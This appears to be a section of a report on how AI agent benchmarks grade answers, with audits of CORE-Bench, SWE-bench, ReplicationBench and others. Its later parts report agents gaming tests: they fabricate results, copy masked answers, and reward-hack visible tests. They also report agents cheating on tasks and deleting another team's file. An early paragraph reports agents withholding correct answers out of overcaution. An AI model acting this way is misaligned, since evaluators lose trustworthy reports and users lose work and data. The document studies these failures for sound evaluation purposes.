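Agents also lose points by leaving answers blank. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks, tells agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld answers even when they had found the right information, because they weren't sure it was enough. ReplicationBench's rule on guessing could have a similar effect, even though a blank there scores no better than a wrong answer. By contrast, Siegel and colleagues told their own CORE-Bench agent to make its "best guess" when unsure what to do. Part of the difference between two agents' scores may therefore come from how cautious their instructions made them.

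### Should format errors count?

Strict formats let a program do the grading. It can compare thousands of values in seconds and will give the same result every time, which a human or a language model may not. Following a specification is also part of scientific work. If the next program in a lab's pipeline reads a column called "mass" and the agent has named it "stellar_mass", that program will crash. ReplicationBench explicitly aims to measure whether agents follow instructions faithfully.

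The penalty for a format error is often far out of proportion to the error. A colleague who received 0.94 instead of 94% would understand it immediately, but a strict grader gives it the same score as a failed analysis. Two models with equal scientific skill can get different scores because one follows the required format more reliably. This matters most when people use the benchmark to judge how much research AI can do, since a format error is usually much easier to fix than a flawed analysis.

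Strict grading of the output format is much easier to justify if the agent knew the format. For Harbor-Index, the Terminal-Bench team rejected tasks whose tests checked a file format or value that the instructions didn't mention or imply. It also rejected tasks that were hard only because of things like decimal precision or unstated key names. In one rejected task from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, the tests required log messages in a format the instructions never specified, so a correct solution failed. The team will also retire tasks from its newer science benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, if they turn out to be underspecified.

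That standard makes a fail fair, but even with perfect instructions, a single score cannot show whether an agent failed at the science or at the formatting.

### Format validators

A validator is a program the agent can run before submitting to check that the file exists, the JSON is valid, and the keys, types and list lengths are right. It must not reveal whether the values are correct, or the agent could keep guessing until it passed. The equivalent for a code task is a public test that calls the function once and checks only the type and shape of its output.

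CORE-Bench provides some evidence that checking the output format helps. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and found that it sometimes failed to create the required `report.json` file or used the wrong keys. They built a modified version, CORE-Agent, with an automatic check for both errors. They also added hints, such as how to extract text from PDFs and when to install software packages.

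| Model | Level | AutoGPT | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Easy | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | Medium | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4o | Hard | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Easy | 8.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medium | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Hard | 2.2% | 16.3% |

The gains are large, but Siegel and colleagues did not test the check without the hints, so its own effect is unknown. The hints probably account for a good part of the improvement. At the easiest level, for example, agents only search existing files, so the advice on PDFs and figures is directly relevant. Running the same agent with and without the check would measure the check's effect and would be fairly inexpensive.

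### Reporting format errors separately

A benchmark can also report the share of tasks that get a readable answer and the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose one agent submits a readable answer to 80% of tasks and gets half of those right, while another submits one to 50% and gets 80% of them right. Both score 40%, but the second agent's main problem is producing a readable answer.

Some benchmarks already publish part of this. Harbor-Index's team sorted 1,232 failed runs into 444 that ran out of time or tokens with no answer, 361 that came close, and 427 that were far off. The grader in *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a bioinformatics benchmark, separately records whether the agent produced the requested final file and how many analysis steps it completed.

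Keeping the files an agent submits also helps. Terminal-Bench 3.0 saves them and sends them to a separate environment for grading. If the team later fixes a test that was too strict, it can regrade the saved files without paying for new runs.

### Answer extraction by a language model

A language model can read answers that a fixed parser can't, such as "the classifier was right 94.2% of the time," so the agent can write its answer in ordinary prose. The model extracts the number and unit, and a program compares the number with the ground truth using an explicit tolerance.

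BixBench, a 2025 computational-biology benchmark, has used several related grading methods. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) reuses its tasks and original graders, which compare text, check whether a number falls within a range, or use a language model to judge the answer, depending on the task. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a version in which a model compares each free-form answer with an expert's solution and marks it right or wrong. This handles differences in wording, but the tolerance is no longer fixed because it depends on the model's judgment.

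In BixBench's multiple-choice version, a second model turns the agent's work into one of the listed options, and that choice is then easy to check. In the original procedure, the second model sees the agent's answer and its analysis notebook, so it could find a correct result in the notebook that the agent overlooked or misreported. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* uses a simpler procedure that gives the second model only the agent's answer and the options.

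The same precaution makes sense for numeric tasks. The extracting model should be given the question and the agent's final answer, but not the ground truth or the analysis. If the agent offers two different numbers, the model should report that there is no single answer instead of choosing the more plausible one. It should also copy the number and unit exactly and leave any conversion to the program, because a model that silently corrects a unit may hide the agent's mistake.

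## How often is the grader wrong, and how are its errors found?

The best-documented grading errors in a replication benchmark are in CORE-Bench, where correcting them by hand raised one agent's score from 78% to 95%. Most of the evidence on unit tests comes from audits of software benchmarks. Neither source gives a general error rate, because auditors usually start with tasks that already look suspicious.

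### Scaffold and grader in the CORE-Bench result

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, the benchmark's hardest level, with the standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Carlini also found correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the leaderboard team spent three days checking the results in December 2025. The score rose to 95% after the team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one whose code needs a dataset that is no longer online.

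The test set has 45 tasks, so the agent passed 19 with CORE-Agent and 35 with Claude Code. After the corrections, it had passed 42 of 44. The new scaffold therefore added 16 passes, and the corrections added a net seven. The net gain is seven instead of eight perhaps because the grader had passed the task that the team later removed, or had already accepted one of the eight.

The scaffold seems to account for about twice as much of the increase as the grader, but the team regraded only the Claude Code run, so some of CORE-Agent's 26 failures may also have been correct answers. On the corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with CORE-Agent and 90% with Claude Code, a gap of three tasks out of 39. That version has different tasks as well as a better grader, so grading may not be the only reason the gap is smaller.

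The scaffold's effect also depends on the model. On the original benchmark, Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. On v1.1, GPT-5.4 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. The scaffold's version can matter too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one release of Codex CLI than with a later one. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a faulty grader until someone has read the failures.

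### What was wrong with the tasks

The team promised to publish its fixes, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* lists them. By June 2026 the team had found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks.

| Cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grading too strict | 7 | The grader accepts a rounded value from a figure but not the full value from a text file |
| Unclear or faulty question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without identifying the dataset |
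| Wrong ground truth | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer is the lowest |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data is no longer online, or the result changes from run to run |

Some of the strict grading came from the zero-width prediction intervals described earlier. In other cases, the question had several right answers and the grader accepted only one. One study's output contains three different p-values that fit the question. Another has two plots of the same quantity that draw the relevant line in different colours. The corrected grader accepts any of these answers.

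Opus 4.5 also often reached a correct answer with a slightly different technique than the benchmark team expected. The grader doesn't check the technique, but a different one can produce a differently rounded number or another name for the same group.

The team also found that in 20 tasks, four of which had errors too, an agent could get the answer from existing files, or by a trivial operation on them, without reproducing the study. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one fault, even though the team had checked every paper's results by hand when building the benchmark. It removed 16 of the 31 and edited the other 15.

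### Why weak agents hid the errors

When Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20% on the hardest level. Many failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software, so they never produced an answer the grader could wrongly reject.

Suppose the grader wrongly fails one correct answer in six, roughly the rate in the Opus 4.5 run, and never passes a wrong one. For 100 tasks, the failures would divide as follows.

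| Tasks the agent answers correctly | Correct answers the grader fails | Real failures | Share of failures that are grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 80 | 4% |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 80 | 13 | 20 | 40% |
| 95 | 16 | 5 | 76% |

The grader is equally error-prone in every row, but its errors make up most of the failures only when the agent is good enough. Ten of the weakest agent's failures would probably include no grading errors, while ten of the strongest agent's would include seven or eight.

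The December announcement also promised to open a private test set of other papers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports on what is probably this set, 30 tasks in physics, engineering, economics and computer science that the team wrote at the same time as the original benchmark. The team first removed 12 tasks, edited eight and added six, leaving 24. It then read the failures of 12 agents on those tasks, found more errors and removed another five.

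On the 19 remaining tasks, the 12 agents scored between 84% and 100%, a difference of three tasks. The high scores on CORE-Bench therefore don't seem to depend on agents or their developers adapting to the public tasks. The second round of removals is less reassuring, because those five tasks had already passed one careful review.

### Unit tests that reject correct code

The largest audits of unit tests concern the software benchmark SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set in February 2026.

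OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. The other is an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

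- In 49, the tests were too narrow, because they required details of the code that the instructions didn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a working repair with any other function name fails.
- In 26, the tests were too wide, because they checked for behaviour the task didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.
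- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faults are easiest to find. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests may explain more of the slow progress that prompted the audit than the models do.

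All 138 tasks had already passed a review by three engineers. A reviewer who reads a test beside the original fix can easily miss a narrow requirement, because the original fix meets it. The fault is much more obvious when a different but correct fix fails the test.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents supervised by a human judged 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

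### Unit tests that pass wrong code

The SWE-Bench Pro audit also looked for tests that check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in only 4.1%. Automated reviewers may find weak tests harder to notice because no error appears when a bad submission passes.

The engineers counted about 180 broken tasks besides those with weak tests. If all of these were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. The benchmark's best score is 80.3%, so the best model must have passed at least 36 of them. It may have guessed what the hidden tests required or remembered it from training, or some of these tasks may have been unfair without being impossible.

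SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks without a correct repair. These errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A small share of false passes can change many ranks when the leading scores are close.

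### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, perhaps because it depends on timing, random numbers or an outside website. Even rare failures add up when a submission has to pass every test. If a task has 50 tests and each fails correct code 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a correct submission fails the task 22% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰).

The computer that runs the task can have a similar effect. In experiments on Terminal-Bench, Anthropic found that some models tried to install software that needed more memory than a tight limit allowed, and the environment crashed before they had written any of their solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and could pass under the same limit. The memory limit therefore partly determined which model looked better. Scientific tasks are especially vulnerable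 to this because they often need large libraries and datasets.

### How far does this carry over to science?

Error rates from software benchmarks don't transfer directly to scientific ones. SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to check one particular repair, which explains many of the narrow and wide tests. In a benchmark like SciCode, scientists write the tests specifically for the task, so the tests are more likely to match the instructions.

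They also have to deal with tolerances, arbitrary signs and random simulations, which most software developers don't. In the scores given earlier, the corrections that Hu and colleagues made to SciCode had a larger effect than anything in the SWE-bench audits. Scientific unit tests can therefore be at least as faulty as software tests, though one benchmark cannot show how common this is.

Biology benchmarks provide some evidence on numeric and short-answer grading. For LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, human experts worked from the same instructions and data as the agents and submitted answers to the same grader. They passed 94 of 159 problems (59.1%) in the first round. Some of the 65 failures came from ambiguous instructions or a mismatch with the ground truth that nobody could immediately explain. Others happened because the experts were short of time or made mistakes in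 the analysis, so the 41% failure rate doesn't measure how often the grader was wrong. An agent that scored 60% on these problems would have about matched the experts' first attempt.

*BixBench-Verified-50* is a subset of BixBench that was cleaned with the help of experts. It removes some faulty questions, rewords others and corrects some expected answers. It deliberately keeps questions that leave out details a competent expert could fill in. This is sensible for a test of research ability, although people may disagree about which details are obvious.

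Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* points out that biologists can often analyse the same data in several valid ways. A benchmark with one expected answer may therefore fail a defensible analysis. This is harder to resolve than many disputes about software, which developers can settle by agreeing on what a program should do. Replication makes the problem easier to handle because the paper being replicated specifies a method, at least where its description is complete.

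### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues developed a checklist for benchmarks that test agents. It divides a benchmark's validity into two conditions:

- *task validity*: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure;
- *outcome validity*: the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent completed the task.

A missing dataset violates the first condition, and a tolerance that accepts a wrong value violates the second. A third part of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether the benchmark's developers estimate the effect of known flaws.

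Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The team chose benchmarks that were popular and covered a range of abilities, so these counts don't show how common faults are in benchmarks generally.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
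| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Handle customer requests | Doing nothing passes the tasks that are meant to be impossible | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Write fast numerical code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers in an array but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | The grader accepts answers with irrelevant extra text, and some empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
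| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Operate a computer | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

In τ-bench, an agent that returned nothing beat a GPT-4o agent that scored 35%. KernelBench is the closest of these benchmarks to scientific code, since its tests compare arrays of numbers with a reference program's output. It uses *fuzz testing*, in which the grader generates many random inputs. If every array has the same shape, the tests cannot catch code that works only for that shape, however many inputs the grader generates.

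Random inputs can also fail to affect the output. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If all the test inputs are negative, the correct output is always zero, so a program that returns zeros without calculating anything passes.

### Ways to check a grader

Some checks need no agent and are easy enough to run on every task before release. The simplest is to run the reference solution through the grader. If it fails, the task is broken. Repeating the run helps find flaky tests, though it can take many repeats. A test that fails correct code 5% of the time will pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

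Submitting the stored answer to a numeric task shows only that the parser and the comparison work. Someone has to rerun the study's code from the agent's starting point to find out whether the task is solvable. Rerunning the code won't reveal a mistake in it, because the code will produce the same wrong value each time.

The opposite check is to submit answers that should fail. An empty submission would have exposed the fault in τ-bench. For code tasks, a benchmark builder can also submit functions that return a constant, such as zero, and copies of the reference function with one deliberate mistake, such as a missing term or a reversed sign. Software engineers call testing with these faulty copies *mutation testing*. If a faulty copy passes, the tests need another input. For numeric tasks, useful wrong answers include round numbers, a typical value for the field and the result of a common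 mistake. Submitting zeros for the gas densities in ReplicationBench would have shown that the tolerance was too wide for two of them.

ProgramBench, a benchmark from Meta in which agents rebuild a program they can run but not read, uses both kinds of check. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that each test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. The dummy check removes tests that everything passes, but a dummy is easy to tell from a working program. A nearly correct program would be a stricter check.

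None of these checks reliably finds a test that rejects valid alternatives, because the reference solution always satisfies its own conventions. To find such a test, the benchmark team needs a second solution from someone who hasn't seen the first, as in LatchBio's study. Agents can provide some of these solutions for less money. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every CORE-Bench v1.1 task with at least one scaffold, which is good evidence that no impossible tasks remain.

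### Reading failures and passes

Once agents have attempted the tasks, their logs are the best source of evidence about grading errors. The strongest agent's failures are worth checking first because they contain the highest share of these errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns across agents, such as easy tasks that every agent fails and agents that succeed only on hard tasks.

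Suspicious passes can be just as useful for finding grader errors. While revising CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of attack. The agents could reach the target server directly from the same network, so they didn't need to attack anything. Blocking this access lowered success rates by 10%. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible.

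For CORE-Bench v1.1, the team read by hand every failed task and every log that language models had flagged. They checked separately whether the agent had reproduced the paper's code correctly and whether it had calculated the final answer correctly. If the agent had done both but the grader had failed it, the team corrected the question, the ground truth or the grader. If the grader had passed the agent but the calculation was wrong or missing, the team removed the task as faulty.

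An agent that ran only the code it needed and calculated the answer properly kept its pass. This seems reasonable for a question about one result, although a pass wouldn't show that the whole study can be reproduced.

The correction seems to have removed most of the strict grading. When the team sorted 56 later failures on v1.1 by cause, only two involved rounding and one involved format. Wrong calculations or the wrong choice of result caused 18, and timeouts caused 17.

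Reading a random sample of an agent's passes gives an estimate of how many are false. If 10% were false, a sample of 30 would include at least one false pass 96% of the time. Finding none is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 10%, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 3%.

Language models make finding these errors much cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses a model to look for contradictions between the parts of a task, such as its instructions and its grading script. BenchGuard found 12 problems in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific coding tasks, that the benchmark's authors confirmed. On BixBench-Verified-50, it found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified, as well as others they had missed. Auditing 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

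A match rate doesn't count false alarms, which people still have to check. A model may also share an agent's misunderstanding of a paper, so it is risky to let the same model write a solution, grade it and audit the grader.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Finds | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | Unsolvable tasks, broken environments, flaky tests | Mistakes in the reference, rejection of valid alternatives |
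| Submit empty or wrong answers | Weak tests, wide tolerances | Mistakes nobody thought to try |
| Have an expert solve the task independently | Unclear instructions, narrow tests | Weak tests |
| Read the strongest agent's failures | False fails | False passes |
| Read a random sample of passes | False passes | Rare faults |
| Audit the task with a language model | Contradictions between instructions, tests and ground truth | Errors that need specialist knowledge |

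### Regrading only the failures

Regrading only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, because false passes go uncorrected. If the regrading is perfect, the rate of false fails in the first section's formula for a published score becomes zero. The score is then *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, where *p* is the share of tasks the agent deserves to pass and *q* is the rate of false passes. This is too high whenever *q* is above zero.

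Regrading only the failures can make a fairly accurate score worse. Suppose an agent deserves to pass 70 of 100 tasks, and the grader wrongly fails seven of those and wrongly passes six of the other 30. The automatic score is 69, because the errors nearly cancel out. Regrading only the failures corrects the seven wrong fails but leaves the six wrong passes, which raises the score to 76. Regrading all 100 tasks would give the correct score of 70.

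The December 2025 correction to CORE-Bench had this bias, since it raised Opus 4.5's score by accepting answers the grader had rejected. The team found the 20 tasks with shortcuts when it also examined passes. Some of the agent's 42 passes may have been unearned, although a shortcut in a task doesn't prove that the agent used it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar bias. It examined tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find overly strict tests and unlikely to find weak ones.

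Regrading a single agent also distorts comparisons. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows a manually validated score for only one of its 49 entries, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in the same scaffold with automatic grading and might also have scored higher after a manual check. Correcting the grader and rerunning it on every agent's saved answers is fairer.

Reviewers can also be too generous when they know which model they are grading or have already seen an argument for passing the answer. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had engineers judge each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. The same precaution would work for regrading answers, preferably with the model's name hidden.

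### What a correction costs

Scores from before and after a benchmark is corrected are not comparable, because the test has changed. Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent scored 42% on CORE-Bench Hard and 82% on v1.1, and a reader could easily mistake the difference for progress by the model. Version 1.1 keeps 29 of the 45 original tasks, 15 of them with changes to the task or its grading, and adds ten new ones.

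If the team corrected only the grader or the ground truth, it can make old and new scores comparable by regrading saved answers, which takes almost no work. If it reworded a question, it has to run the agents again, because they might have answered the new wording differently, and some older models may no longer be available by then. Running the same models on both versions at the same time, as Hu and colleagues did for SciCode, avoids this problem and gives readers a rough way to relate old scores to new ones.

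In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score is useful only if the subset is large enough. The team found no fault in only 14 CORE-Bench Hard tasks, so one task would change an agent's score on them by about seven percentage points.

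## Does a passing result show that the analysis was done?

A grader can check a number against the right ground truth, with a sensible tolerance, and still give credit for an analysis that was never done. To test for this in ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues measured how many tasks models could pass without running code, and how much scores rose when the researchers left the published results in the papers.

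### Unearned numbers and unearned code

A numeric task can give an unearned pass in several ways:

- The model remembers the result because the paper was in its training data.
- The agent copies the result from the paper, if nobody masked it.
- The agent guesses, and the tolerance is wide enough to accept the guess.
- Two errors cancel. Suppose an agent doubles both the speed of a galaxy's outflow and the distance the gas has travelled. The outflow rate is mass × speed / distance, so it comes out right.

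In the last case the agent did run an analysis, and its log shows no sign of a shortcut.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, uses the term "result fabrication" for a reported figure that no run produced, whether the agent invented it or copied it from the paper. Grading the final write-up against a rubric can't catch this, because the fabricated number meets the criteria. Checking that the agent submitted code doesn't help either, since the code may look plausible.

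Code tasks are harder to pass with a single remembered number, because the function has to return the right output for several inputs. But an agent that can see the tests may write code that works only for them. In the star-selection example, a function could recognise the three invented tables and return the right rows without containing any rule for selecting stars. An agent that can change the test files may be able to pass without writing working code.

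Satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose is usually called "reward hacking". Thaman (2026) built the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* to include opportunities for it, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with a function used in the evaluation.

Sometimes an agent can find the solution instead of working it out. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks used to test the Laguna models were vulnerable to this to some degree. Agents could find answers in version histories left in the task files or look up reference solutions on the web.

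### Scores without running any code

Ye and colleagues ran a "no-computation" baseline in which the agents had no tools for running code and had to submit a best guess for every task. They ran it ten times per paper, with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). The table shows the range of the two results beside each model's normal score.

| Model | Without code | Normal average |
|---|---|---|
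| GPT-5 | 1.8–2.5% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0–5.1% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1–5.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9–6.0% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6–8.1% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 7.1–8.0% | 14% |
| o3 | 8.0–8.3% | 16% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that leakage is not a concern in their setup. That seems right for GPT-5, but o3 scores 8% without code, which is a lot given that it scores only 16% with code. If o3 had guessed all of these answers in its normal runs, about half of its score would come from guessing. This is an extreme case, because the normal instructions forbid guessing and o3 could probably calculate some of the same answers. Still, guessing could hide real differences in skill, since GPT-5 beats o3 by only two points in normal runs but scores about six points lower than o3 without code.

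The paper calls these figures "memorization rates", but they also include good guesses. The expected answer to one task is 1, for a perfect match between two maps. Another task asks for the temperature of a calibrator, and the answer is 298 kelvin, about room temperature. Comparing papers published before and after a model's training data ends could separate memory from guessing, since memory can help only with the older ones. The distinction matters for repairing the benchmark because a narrower tolerance or a different question may fix a guessable task, but it won't help if the model remembers the exact value.

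Ye and colleagues also warn that the baseline is not a strict upper limit on contamination. For instance, an agent with working tools could glance at the data, see roughly what range the answer must lie in, and guess better than it could without code.

### Masking the papers

Removing results from a paper by hand is slow, so Ye and colleagues used a language model. They split each paper into pieces about a paragraph long and had the model reproduce each piece exactly, with the target values replaced by a marker. They also gave the model the abstract, the task descriptions and the expected answers so it could identify these values. They then had a language model search the masked paper for any values that could still help with the tasks. The process cost less than $5 per paper. They also removed the figures.

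Ye read runs with suspiciously high scores, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, and found a handful of masking problems that had been missed at first. A search for the expected value can also miss a result that the reader can work out. If a paper says that 40 of 200 galaxies have an outflow, masking "20%" in the next paragraph doesn't hide the result. Masking too much can remove a setting the agent needs for the analysis.

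To see what masking prevents, the team ran the agents on unmasked papers with everything else unchanged, once for ResearchBench and again for ReplicationBench.

| Model | ResearchBench, masked | ResearchBench, unmasked | ReplicationBench, masked | ReplicationBench, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 46% | 19% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 25% | 14% | 23% |
| o3 | 20% | 17% | 16% | 24% |
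| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 18% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 22% | 19% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose by 27 points on ReplicationBench and by more on ResearchBench. o4-mini gained nine or ten points both times. The scores of GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models fell slightly, but this is probably noise, since each unmasked score comes from a single run. Noise may also explain why o3 fell in one experiment and rose in the other.

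The difficulty-weighted scores are further evidence of copying. On the masked ResearchBench papers, giving harder tasks more weight lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 13.4% to 11.0%. On the unmasked papers, it made almost no difference (46.3% and 46.0%). Copying an answer is equally easy whether the task would take an expert minutes or weeks.

All these agents had a prompt that forbade using values quoted in the paper and called it cheating. Ye and colleagues found that agents often copied a value only after several failed attempts at the task. The hardest tasks may therefore be the most likely to produce passes based on copied values.

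Masking cannot remove what a model has memorized. It also makes the task slightly artificial, because a scientist replicating a paper can normally see its results and use them to find mistakes.

### What experts found in the agents' logs

Ten authors with papers in the benchmark read the agents' full logs, or traces. Each author assessed runs by three models on the author's highest-scoring paper and gave three scores. *Intent interpretation* measures how well the agent understood the task, and *quality of execution* measures its reasoning and code. Both go from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect). The cheating score goes from 1 (blatant cheating) to 4 (no evidence of cheating).

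| Model | Cheating (of 4, higher is cleaner) | Intent interpretation (of 5) | Quality of execution (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.85 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.58 | 4.26 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.51 | 3.08 | 2.81 |

The experts judged 80% of the runs clean. About 10% raised minor concerns, such as an unexplained jump in the reasoning, and another 10% were strongly suspicious or blatant, including some with completely fabricated results. If each expert read one run per model, only six of 30 runs were less than clean, so the true share of such runs could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Ye and colleagues don't report how many of the suspicious runs earned points, so the share of unearned passes is unknown. These were early runs, and the team saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in the final runs, after it had improved the prompts and the masking.

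The experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood the tasks and carried them out better than o3, but the automatic grader gave o3 the higher ResearchBench score. This is partly because Claude often ran out of time or tokens and got zero for the whole paper.

Some problems were easy to spot. One expert complained that the agent never did a required fit and "just 'estimated via visual inspection'". Spotting others required detailed knowledge of the method. In one run, the agent fitted a galaxy's spectral lines over a wavelength range too narrow to include all of them, so its measure of the fit's quality was meaningless.

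Ye found that agents were usually open about obvious shortcuts and often mentioned them in code comments. But many errors were too subtle for Ye to notice, even with a background in astrophysics. This limits what a general reviewer can conclude from a log that looks clean.

### A sound approach with the wrong values

An agent that fails a task may still have done useful analysis. One example is the run described earlier in which o3 compared models with the wrong formula. The task was to calculate each model's Bayesian evidence, the probability the model gives to the observed data, averaged over its possible parameter values. The evidence typically rises steeply until the model is complex enough to fit the data, then falls slowly as further parameters add little.

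o3's code used this formula:

score = −½ *N* ln(RSS/*N*) − ½ *M* ln *N*

Here *N* is the number of data points, *M* is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared differences between the model and the data. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises each extra parameter. With 100 data points, another parameter improves the score only if it cuts the RSS by more than about 4.5%. A formula that weighs fit against complexity differently can favour a different model.

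The expert who read the run thought o3 had captured the "spirit" of the task, because its results showed the steep rise and slow decline even though the values were wrong. The expert called this notable because the demonstration isn't trivial. Failing the run is still fair, since the paper gives the correct equation. But o3 got the same zero as an agent that made up its numbers, even though a scientist could have repaired o3's work by replacing one formula.

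### How often do agents cheat on other tasks?

Newer measurements cover many more runs, but few involve science. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Across 20 models, the rate of cheating ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, though the uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

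Differences this big could distort a replication benchmark. Suppose two agents can each complete 40 of 100 tasks properly. If one cheats successfully on 1% of the other 60 tasks and the other on 50%, they score about 41 and 70. But Gray Swan's rates don't transfer directly to replication, because the opportunities to cheat are different.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it examined in cybersecurity tests cheated. It defined cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope, and it counted failed attempts. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. These tests reward breaking into computer systems, so models probably break rules more often in them than in data analysis.

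Seeing another agent's cheating accepted can also make agents more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

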